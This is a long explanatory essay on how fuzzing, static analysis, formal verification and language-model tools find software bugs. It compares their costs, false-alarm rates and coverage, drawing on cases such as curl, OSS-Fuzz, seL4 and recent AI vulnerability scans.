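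When a fuzzer checks a program against a rule, a crash is evidence of a bug only if the rule is correct. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes checks, written with help from language models, that test whether related inputs give suitably related results. One check, for a library that reads the data format YAML, produced 141 crashes, all false alarms, because the rule did not hold for one of the ways YAML stores text. The researchers gave ChatGPT the check, an explanation of the mistake and an example input, and asked it to correct the check. Three hours of fuzzing with the new version produced 162 crashes, all from the same faulty rule. Each crash came with an input, so a maintainer could have reproduced every one of these false alarms.

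### The price of the next bug

Fuzzing also gets more expensive the longer it goes on. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same period took a multiple of the machines needed for the one before it. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to get.

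They explain this with a simple model of a fuzzer that picks inputs at random. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability p_i, the expected number of different bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose a program has five bugs, and an input triggers them with probabilities of one in a million, one in ten million, and so on down to one in ten billion. Ten million inputs will find 1.7 of the five on average, a hundred million will find 2.7, and a billion will find 3.7. Each further bug takes ten times as many inputs as the last, but only because the bugs differ so much in rarity. If all five were equally rare, the second would take barely more inputs than the first. Böhme and Falk's measurements suggest that real programs are more like the first case.

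The experiments simulated thousands of machines by speeding up recordings of ordinary fuzzing runs. This assumes that the machines share their progress instantly and without overhead, so finding a new bug probably takes more computing than estimated. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of when to run extra fuzzing, gives some idea of the effort needed in practice. One rule for allocating extra sessions used 11,084 sessions to find 121 vulnerabilities, about 92 sessions each. Another used 35,925 and found 209. The additional 88 vulnerabilities therefore took about 282 sessions each, about three times as many.

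Whoever owns the computers pays the rising cost. A maintainer spends no longer on the thousandth crash report than on the first, so their workload falls as the fuzzer runs out of bugs to find. A language model can keep writing reports even when it has few bugs left to find.

Böhme and Falk's result also gives maintainers a reason to fix what fuzzers report. If Google found five more bugs by using a hundred times as many machines, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase to find five that Google had missed. But the attacker could find the five Google found with far less computing, and could exploit them if the maintainers hadn't fixed them.

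### Fuzz targets written by language models

In the formula, a bug in code that the fuzz target never calls has zero probability of being found, no matter how many machines are used. Somebody has to write another target. According to SecurityWeek, Google's engineers estimated that good coverage of tinyxml2, a small library, would have taken a person at least a day, and that covering every OSS-Fuzz project by hand would take several years.

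Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes using a language model to write fuzz targets. A tool picks a poorly tested part of a project, and the model writes a fuzz target for it. The system then compiles the target and runs it to see whether it reaches new code. If the target doesn't compile, the model tries again. On tinyxml2, code coverage rose from 38% to 69% with no human help.

A model can make mistakes in a fuzz target without taking up a maintainer's time. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, the target fails to compile. If the target does nothing useful, coverage stays flat. People need to get involved only when something crashes.

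By November 2024 the system had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). OSS-Fuzz had already spent hundreds of thousands of hours fuzzing these projects. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out a month later. Google believes the existing human-written fuzz targets could not have found it. Another was in a function of the cJSON library that already had a human-written target. A second target can find bugs even in code that counts as covered, because running a line once doesn't test it under every setting.

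That is a modest rate, roughly one vulnerability for every ten projects, but each came with a crash to prove it. Google gives no figure for false crashes, which are the method's main weakness. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Google employees, aims to reduce them. A model-written target may call a function with values that the rest of the program would never pass to it. The function then crashes repeatably, but the fault is in the target.

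*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libaom, a video library. A model-written target let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always set aside only enough memory for the smaller one. Whenever the fuzzer chose the larger, libaom read past the end of the memory, and the failure appeared deep inside the library's code. Another language model, which checked the failure automatically, wrongly attributed it to the library.

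Lyu and colleagues compared four systems that use language models to write fuzz targets, including their own, on 20 libraries. Each system filtered its own crashes, and the researchers then checked by hand the ones it labelled as library bugs.

| System | Crashes labelled as library bugs | Genuine bugs | Labelled crashes per genuine bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 18 |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 316 |
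| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 110 |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 1.3 |

If a person needs half an hour to review each crash, finding PromeFuzz's only genuine bug takes 158 hours, and finding each of FuzzAgent's takes 38 minutes. All four systems produced real crashes, but in three of them a crash was at best about as likely to reveal a genuine bug as the average report sent to curl in 2025.

Human-written targets in OSS-Fuzz mostly avoid this problem because the project's own developers write them. By writing a target, they accept that the library should handle anything the target does. When an outsider writes the target, the maintainer hasn't agreed to this and has to work out whether the bug is in the library or the target.

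FuzzAgent tries to settle that question before anyone reports the crash by comparing the values in the running program at the moment of failure with the library's documented requirements. Of its 26 mistakes, the researchers caught 20 when they tried to reproduce the bugs. They withdrew the other six only after hearing from maintainers. Maintainers have so far acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs that remained. When Lyu and colleagues switched to a newer language model and had it judge the 20 mistakes again, it correctly attributed 14 of them to the target. They replayed only the mistakes, so the test doesn't show whether the newer model would also have rejected genuine bugs.

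## Static analysis and formal verification: warnings and proofs

Unlike a fuzzer, a static analyser never runs the code, so its warnings don't include an input that reproduces the bug, and someone has to read the source code to work out whether each one is true. Formal verification, by contrast, produces a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. A small program can check the proof, so people mainly have to check the specification. Both methods are much older than language models, so there is a long record of how much work it takes to use their results.

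### One warning, step by step

Many programming rules are easy to check in source code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), an account of building the commercial analyser Coverity, gives the example that a program must release every lock it acquires. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If one part never releases it, the others may wait forever.

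Suppose a program counts visitors with this function, written in C:

```c
void add_visit(int shared)
{
    if (shared) lock();
    visits = visits + 1;
    if (shared) unlock();
}
```

The function needs the lock only when other parts of the program use the same counter, which `shared` indicates. A simple analyser doesn't know the value of `shared`, so at the first test it follows both possibilities, one in which the function takes the lock and one in which it doesn't. At the second test it follows both possibilities again. That makes four paths:

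| First test | Second test | What happens to the lock | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | taken, then released | yes |
| true | false | taken and never released | no |
| false | true | released without being taken | no |
| false | false | never touched | yes |

The analyser warns that the function can finish without releasing the lock. This could happen only if `shared` changed between the two tests, and nothing changes it. The warning is a false positive, and a developer can see this quickly because the function is five lines long.

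More careful analysers remember what each test implied and discard the impossible paths. Coverity's research prototype could do this only partly, and only towards the end of its development. Every further independent test doubles the number of paths, so a function with thirty such tests has more than a billion. Analysers therefore have to merge paths or stop early, and they lose the information that would have ruled a path out. The reason a path is impossible may also lie somewhere else, for example in a convention that every caller of the function follows. Better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely, because Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether a given line will ever run.

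In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four conventional analysers and seven tools built on language models over 24 active open-source projects and modules. About 92% of a sample of 6,442 warnings were false. In 861 cases the tool failed to track what happened when one function called another. In another 3,734 it misjudged the role of some point in the program, for instance by treating harmless data as something an attacker could control. The 92% figure combines both kinds of tool, though both did badly. A coding agent classified most of the warnings, and people checked samples of its work.

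A maintainer can confirm some warnings in seconds, though working out the consequences of the mistake takes longer. Coverity found the test `geteuid == 0` in the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix-like computers. The programmer meant to write `geteuid() == 0`, which calls a function to check whether the program is running with administrator rights. Without the brackets, the code compares the function's location in memory with zero, and the two are never equal. The mistake let any user of a machine take full control of it.

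### How many false warnings people accept

In the experience of Bessey and colleagues, people begin to ignore a tool when more than about 30% of its warnings are false. True bugs get lost among the false ones, and developers start to dismiss complicated true warnings as well. Their company aimed for a false-warning rate below 20% in its established checks. If the first three or so warnings were false, people tended to dismiss the tool altogether. These are a vendor's rules of thumb, but the vendor had about 700 customers by the end of 2009 and lost sales when its tool gave too many false warnings.

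Google set a stricter limit for Tricorder, the system that shows its developers warnings during code review. Sadowski and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that fewer than 10% of a check's warnings must be "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer takes no useful action. A correct warning therefore counts against the check if developers ignore it, but a technically wrong one that leads them to improve the code does not.

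Few tools would meet these limits. Li and colleagues found that the lowest share of false warnings from any tool was 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java, so on Java no tool met even Coverity's looser limit. The reports that curl received in 2025 would almost certainly have failed too, even if those describing ordinary bugs counted as correct. A company can switch off an analyser that gives too many false warnings, but curl's maintainers had no similar way to stop strangers from sending reports produced with language models.

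Bessey and colleagues concluded that a true warning becomes a false positive in practice when people misunderstand it. One programmer wrongly insisted to Coverity's staff that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array, and the two sides agreed to disagree. For years the company left out checks for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time. Those errors were fairly easy to find but hard to explain to users. By Bessey and colleagues' reasoning, a language model that finds subtler bugs also needs to explain them better, and several hundred lines of text probably won't do that.

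Improving a tool can also cause trouble. One customer had about 2,400 warnings and fixed around 1,200, then upgraded to a newer version of Coverity, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings usually recorded the existing ones, left them alone and fixed only new ones. This has some merit because any change to old code can break something. Maintainers may face the same choice whenever a stronger language model comes out.

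The Coverity account is also relevant to the best argument for machine-found bugs, that models find defects everyone else has missed. Bessey and colleagues treat it almost as a law that a reasonable tool will always find bugs in a large system nobody has checked before. They add that even a much better tool rarely finds everything a weaker one does. Some of the bugs language models find in old code are therefore what one should expect from any new kind of tool.

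Static analysis has led to many fixes in open source. In 2006 Coverity began scanning 35 open-source projects in a scheme that the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored until 2009. The scheme later grew to more than 300 projects, whose developers fixed over 15,000 bugs, according to a conference presentation by David Maxwell. That is around fifty bugs per project, about the same average as OSS-Fuzz had reached by 2025, though neither figure measures how many of the bugs mattered. Haldar's *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* summarises research that found very few of the problems static analysis detected at Google were serious. The researchers attributed this to Google's other checks on code, such as review, tests and trial releases.

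Given the reading times and error rates that Tencent's developers reported, finding each true warning takes at least 40 to 80 minutes of reading. The curl project spent far more time per confirmed vulnerability in 2025, but Tencent's figure includes ordinary bugs.

### Specification, proof and checker

Formal verification of `add_visit` would instead start with someone writing a specification, such as "If the lock is free when the function starts, it is free when the function ends, whatever the value of `shared`." The proof would then show that the function takes and releases the lock if `shared` is true, and does neither if it is false. It must also show that the line between the two tests can't change `shared`, because otherwise the tests might disagree.

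People write such proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two widely used systems of this kind. The checker doesn't have to guess which paths are possible, because the proof must cover all of them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof-writing is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. Nobody has to read the rejected attempts, or even the successful one.

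Someone does have to read the specification. The one above doesn't constrain the number of visits, so a version of `add_visit` that took the lock and released it without counting the visit would satisfy it. Someone also has to interpret a failed proof, which may mean that the code has a bug, that the specification is too strict, or that the person or model writing the proof has not found the right argument.

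### What proofs used to cost

seL4, a microkernel, is the usual example of the price. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what the other programs may do. It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify its 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). This comes to about 435 lines of code per person per year.

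In their 2009 paper on seL4, Klein and colleagues reported that testing found 16 defects in the C code before verification, and that verification found another 144. Those 144 were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the design, rather than deep flaws in an algorithm, because the team had already proved the detailed design correct.

CompCert, a compiler for C, was another early success, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major achievements in verifying large software. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and CompCert's proofs establish that its translation preserves what the program does. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the project behind Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.

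*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) provides an unusually fair comparison of CompCert with other compilers. Over three years, Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and ran them through different compilers. If the compiled programs gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on some valid programs. In CompCert, they found wrong-code errors only in places the proofs didn't cover. Some were in an early stage of translation that nobody had verified, and others arose because the proof's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the developers fixed these errors, about six years of processor time found no more, while the same testing kept finding errors in the optimising stages of the other compilers.

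### Bugs at the edge of a proof

The errors in CompCert were typical of verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

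This is encouraging for reviewers, because they know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these edges that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

*who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the data-compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The author then attacked it with fuzzers and Claude. According to the results quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. The testing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on.

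A proof about a design can miss even more, since the code may not match the design. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an account of work on the Monad blockchain, describes a proof that caught problems in the design but could miss others where the code departed from it. For another feature, the company verified the code itself, and the proof exposed an error that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

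Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about verification but gets little confidence from hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system, because people mean so many different things by the term. It is sensible to ask which property they proved, about which version of the code, and under which assumptions.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert work for each project. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, so they had already been fuzzed heavily, and the project drew specifications from their fuzz targets.

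The procedure had four steps:

1. A tool converted an existing fuzz target into a formal specification. Where the fuzzer had tried many inputs, the specification covered every input up to a fixed size.
2. The researchers worked with the compiled program, in the machine instructions of RISC-V, a type of processor.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it.
4. If Claude found a bug on the way, it prepared a fix, since nobody can prove that a program never crashes when it sometimes does.

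The property, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, is that for any input under 64 MB the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build in). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction of them, even if it runs for years on thousands of machines.

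The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which would have taken thousands of person-years to write at seL4's pace. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian-language news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. People will not read all of these proofs and do not need to, because the checker verifies them.

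Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. The bugs included logic errors and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. One of the overflows, in the XML library libexpat, has a CVE record.

Anthropic sells Claude and is reporting on its own project. This matters more for the claim about bugs than for the proofs, which a checker accepts or rejects regardless of who wrote them. The "hundreds" of bugs could include many that no user would ever meet, because a proof must cover every input and Claude had to fix whatever stood in the way, however obscure. Maintainers still have to review those fixes, and users get the proved version only if the maintainers accept them. Each later change to the library produces different machine code, which needs a new or updated proof.

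The guarantee also has limits that a user could easily overlook:

- It covers 239 entry points, about two per library. Code that none of those test programs calls remains unproved.
- It stops at 64 MB. Some arithmetic errors appear only when a length passes 4 GB, where a 32-bit number runs out of room.
- OpenNET lists problems with several threads running at once, with libraries that a program loads when it starts, and with hardware that misbehaves. The proofs assume all of these away.
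- It describes RISC-V code, but most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is harder to model and much more widely used. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the companies Zellic and V12 published a proof covering the whole execution of an x86 Linux program.

Working on compiled code does remove the need to trust the compiler. A proof about source code holds for the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and Yang and colleagues had shown how often compilers go wrong.

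Most of the proofs also don't establish that a library gives the right answer. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could pass, as long as it never crashed. Anthropic went further in a couple of cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. To check the description itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases.

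### What people still have to read

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They describe how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 proposed fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the software is correct.

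Proofs written by AI agents can still leave people a lot to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's system of the same name proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, for example that somebody who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust or check. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but reading 26,000 lines of dense mathematics would take a volunteer maintainer a very long time.

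| Method | What it delivers | What a person must still check | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | A failure and the input that causes it | Whether the fault is in the program or the test, how serious it is, and the fix | Code that no fuzz target calls, inputs it never tries, and wrong results that don't make the program fail |
| Static analysis | A warning about a place in the code, often with a path to it | Whether the path can run and whether the fault matters | Faults that break none of its rules, and code it cannot parse or chooses to skip |
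| Formal verification | A proof that a property holds for every input covered | Whether the specification and assumptions are right, and any fixes made along the way | Anything outside the specification or the model of the machine |

All three have trouble with logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Verification could have caught curl's certificate bug, for example, but only if somebody had written down exactly which certificates curl should accept. A language model can look for such bugs without a formal rule, but the maintainer receives a prose argument without a crash or a proof to support it.

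## How often language models are right

In published figures, the share of language models' bug reports that were confirmed ranges from about 5%, for the reports curl received in 2025, to 97% at wolfSSL, a maker of encryption software. These figures come from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what these systems have achieved on real code. Better models account for part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from differences in which findings people counted, what they accepted as correct and who judged them.

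### From suspicion to test

In 2025, the security researcher Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model code to read from a file server built into Linux, without any tools (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). He first tested it on a vulnerability he had already found. In 100 runs, the model reported that vulnerability 8 times and reported something false 28 times, so about 22% of its reports were right. In the output of further runs, he noticed a similar, previously unknown vulnerability, which became CVE-2025-37899.

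Most later systems also let the model test what it suspects. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Revelio*, describe a system that looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs:

1. A cheap model reads every source file several times, with a different kind of mistake in view each time, and lists suspected flaws. One entry might be that an image file can declare a length greater than the memory set aside for it.
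2. The system merges duplicates, drops suspicions that fall outside its scope and ranks the rest.
3. A stronger model takes the most promising suspicions and tries to write an input that triggers each one. It runs the program, examines the result and tries again.
4. The system reports a flaw only if a sanitizer detects it while the program runs.

A fuzzer starts from inputs and a static analyser from rules, but a language model starts by reading the code, much as a human reviewer does. It can therefore flag a possible fault of an unfamiliar kind and then choose an input to test for it, but it can also misread the code. Hou and colleagues accept many false suspicions in step 1 because step 4 removes them with little effort.

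Step 4 works only for faults that a sanitizer can detect. For a logic bug such as curl's certificate mistake, a reviewer, often a second language model, has to judge the argument.

The tools and instructions around a model, which researchers call its harness, can change the results as much as the model does. *Code-Augur* (2026) compared the Code-Augur system with two others on the same projects and budgets, running each with a Claude model and a DeepSeek model. Code-Augur found 34 to 63% more bugs than the other two, and on average it found more with the DeepSeek model than they did with Claude.

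Even changing the prompt can affect how often a model is right. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) replaced a bare request for vulnerabilities with detailed guidance on what to look for and what to ignore. With the guidance, GLM-5.1 found 72 confirmed vulnerabilities per scan instead of about 31, but its share of false reports rose from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5's share fell from 10% to 6.5%. A precision figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and target, and may not hold if any of them changes.

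### The published record

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep made one of the first finds by a language model. Extensive fuzzing had missed the bug, a memory error in the very widely used database program SQLite. One find shows that such a system can work, but we can't tell how often it is right without also counting its false alarms.

RepoAudit is a research tool that uses a model to follow data from function to function. By May 2025, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 174 of the 185 new bugs it reported (94%). It searches for memory leaks, use of memory the program has already released, and use of pointers that point nowhere. A maintainer can often confirm such mistakes by reading the code. Under curl's policy, though, many of them would be ordinary bugs.

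XBOW, a commercial system, sent 1,060 reports to bounty programmes on HackerOne. By June 2025 the programmes had ruled on 886 of them and judged 72% to be genuine. If they had rejected every report still open, the share would have been 60%. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the figure measures the combined accuracy of the model and its human reviewers.

A much larger sample came in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released only to selected partners, had reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, many in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings assessed by then, so about 165 failed. In the same month, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a product that anyone can buy.

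By October 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, had reached a similar figure. It was right 94.5% of the time when Galea Curmi and Wilde ran it on Conduit, their codename for a program that passes requests to AI services. An average scan produced about 53 findings that the model kept after rechecking them, and later checks rejected or could not settle three of those.

| System | Confirmed | Out of | Who judged |
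|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, May 2025 | 94% | 185 reported bugs | The projects' maintainers |
| XBOW, June 2025 | 72% | 886 reports with a verdict | The bounty programmes that received them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 90.6% | 1,752 assessed findings | Independent security firms |
| Aikido Attack, May 2026 | 96% | No count in the survey by Lbath and colleagues | A security firm |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, October 2026 | 94.5% | About 53 findings per scan, in two scans | Other language models, plus a working demonstration |

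In 2025, curl's team spent 1.5 to 12 person-hours reviewing each report, which came to 30 to 240 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. On an optimistic reading of the table, reports as good as Mythos Preview's would have reduced the time per confirmed vulnerability to between 1.7 and 13 hours.

By contrast, in a project-scale comparison first published in January 2026, Li and colleagues found that about 92% of the sampled warnings were false. They tested five specialised model-based detectors, including RepoAudit, and two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, as well as conventional analysers.

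Li and colleagues sorted 5,896 false warnings by cause. The two most common causes, misjudging the role of some point in the program and failing to follow the program from one function to another, accounted for 78%. Another 9% came from overlooking an important step in complicated code. Conventional analysers are prone to the same mistakes, but the model-based tools also failed in ways of their own. A model can often guess what a function does from its name, but it needs to have read the right code to judge whether the function's callers have already checked the data. Both kinds of tool did substantially better on known vulnerabilities when they had precise descriptions of a project's own functions, which suggests that missing knowledge of the project was a large part of the problem.

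### Why the figures can't be averaged

The figures in the table and the 92% measure different things, so combining them doesn't show that models are right about half the time. Most of the differences make the high figures look better than they would if all were measured the same way.

Some of these figures come from selected results. XBOW's staff read its reports first. The Mythos Preview figure covers only the findings that had been assessed, and if assessors began with the most convincing ones, the rest will be right less often. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest false-report rate of the 24 combinations of model and harness that Galea Curmi and Wilde tried, so its rate partly reflects luck. The median combination was wrong 16% of the time and the worst 34.5%, and an earlier release of the same DeepSeek model was wrong 26% of the time. Li and colleagues, by contrast, sampled from whatever the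 tools produced.

A system can also achieve high precision by reporting few bugs. GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, was wrong 15% of the time on Conduit, but it found 121 confirmed vulnerabilities per scan, compared with 50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone reviewing a GLM-5.3 scan would have had about 18 more false reports to deal with, but also 71 more genuine ones. Most people would accept the extra false reports if the vulnerabilities mattered, even though GLM-5.3's error rate is higher.

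The targets differ too. Conduit is a fairly new kind of program, and the 150 or so files the researchers scanned were all in TypeScript, which rules out most of the memory errors common in C. A tool that does well there might do much worse on curl, where people have already fixed the easy bugs.

People also disagree about what counts as correct. RepoAudit's 94% refers to bugs, while the figures for Mythos Preview and DeepSeek refer to vulnerabilities. The scans of Conduit found 265 distinct vulnerabilities and 511 ordinary defects, so counting both would nearly triple the yield. A report of curl's certificate bug would be correct by RepoAudit's definition, but incorrect if it called the bug a vulnerability.

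The last difference is who judged the findings. Maintainers or bounty programmes judged the reports of RepoAudit and XBOW, and they had no reason to be generous. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview figure itself and presumably hired the firms that confirmed the findings. No maintainer judged the Conduit findings in the DeepSeek figure. Instead, a model from another company read the source code, and then a demonstration had to work. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a maintainer might still treat some of these findings as an accepted risk, or might have blocked the attack outside the scanned code. They add that maintainers' feedback suggests models usually overstate severity.

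Curl's experience suggests that measured accuracy depends heavily on who judges the reports. In spring 2026, only about one in seven reports proved to be a vulnerability by curl's rules, though by October Stenberg considered most incoming reports accurate. An independent firm that checked only whether each fault was real would probably have counted far more of the spring reports as correct.

### Bugs that fuzzers had missed

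Precision is only half of the case for model-found bugs. The other half is that the models find faults which heavy testing left behind.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested systems that had to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The final took place in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and the systems found most of them, along with 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about 152 dollars per task. Each task was a piece of software to search, which might yield several bugs or none. Many of the systems combined language models with ordinary fuzzers, so the results are not due to the models alone.

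Planted flaws are imperfect substitutes for natural ones because the organisers had to think of them first. Developers can also tune later systems against a set they already have. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports finding 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the competition's C and C++ set, but the 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities it reports in 19 open-source projects are better evidence. The system confirms each finding with the same fuzzers and sanitizers that OSS-Fuzz uses, so each one comes with a reproducer.

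Revelio's results bear most directly on fuzzing. Hou and colleagues ran it on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing continuously for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown memory vulnerabilities, seven of which received CVE records. The inputs that triggered them went through test programs the projects already had. If OSS-Fuzz runs those same programs, it could have produced the same inputs but did not in years of fuzzing. This fits Böhme and Falk's account, in which the bugs that remain are those that random inputs almost never trigger. A model that has read the code can work out which length field has to exceed which limit to trigger such a bug.

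Some of these bugs are very old. Mythos Preview found a flaw more than two decades old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security audits. The flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. It lets an attacker put a machine out of service, which is serious for a server but much less so than taking it over. Anthropic reported several dozen other findings across a thousand runs on OpenBSD. In 2026, the security company AISLE reported six high and critical vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, the video software used in many players and browsers, including a 19-year-old memory error.

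Public records show the same trend on a larger scale. Lbath and colleagues counted CVE records for severe bugs at least ten years old in software where they could date the faulty code. From July to October 2026, these records appeared at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. They are cautious about the cause because most of the rise followed the general growth in CVE records, few records name the tool that found the bug, and they could date only 2 to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel.

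Coverity's history suggests that any new kind of tool would have found some of these bugs. But that doesn't easily explain why language models keep finding bugs in projects like OpenBSD and SQLite, which have already been checked with nearly every earlier kind of tool.

### What a clean scan means

Recall is the fraction of the existing defects that a tool finds. Reviewers can check the defects a tool reports, but its recall on real software is usually unknown because nobody has a list of the defects it missed. Without knowing recall, a maintainer can't judge whether a scan that found nothing means the code has few defects.

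curl gives a cautionary example. On 11 May 2026, Stenberg announced that Mythos had found a single vulnerability in curl, as AISLE (2026) recounts. One might have concluded that little was left to find. AISLE then reported six more in June, and one of that month's fixes concerned a bug 25 years old. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* quotes AISLE's breakdown of the release, which fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE took credit for six, the next AI-based organisation had three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each.

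AISLE sells this kind of analysis, and its statements don't quite agree. A headline on its website says that OpenAI and Anthropic had found no vulnerabilities in curl before AISLE found six, but its June post opens with the one that Mythos found. Curl's records are a better guide because they name the finders. They credit Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research with finding and helping to fix a flaw that let curl reuse an existing connection even after a program had changed certificate settings that should have prevented it. That entry supports AISLE's claim to have found genuine vulnerabilities in curl, but the total of six and the ranking of its rivals are the company's own tally. Counting credits also ignores how much time and money each team spent. In November, after AISLE's full audit, a scan by Anthropic produced 45 more suspected vulnerabilities.

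Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment gives a firmer idea of how much one scan misses. They ran each of their 24 combinations twice on Conduit and pooled the results, which contained 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. The best combination, built on GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two scans. The true total is at least 265, so this combination found at most 60% of the vulnerabilities over two scans and at most 46% in an average scan. The other models did worse, and 38 of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one model.

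Repeating a scan with the same model can make code look more thoroughly checked than it is. GLM-5.3 found about 121 vulnerabilities per scan of Conduit and 160 across both scans, so about 82 appeared both times. If the two scans were independent samples, that overlap would suggest that a single scan catches 68% of the vulnerabilities and that Conduit contains about 180. But scans with the other models had already shown that it contains at least 265. A model evidently tends to miss the same bugs twice, so a maintainer learns more from a second scan with a different model than from a repeat.

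A model can also inspect the function that contains a bug and not report it. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models the same debugging tools and the Windows kernel without its source code, and they found 146 unknown defects. The researchers checked 110 of these findings for such misses, and in 77 cases another model had inspected the same function and never reported a bug there.

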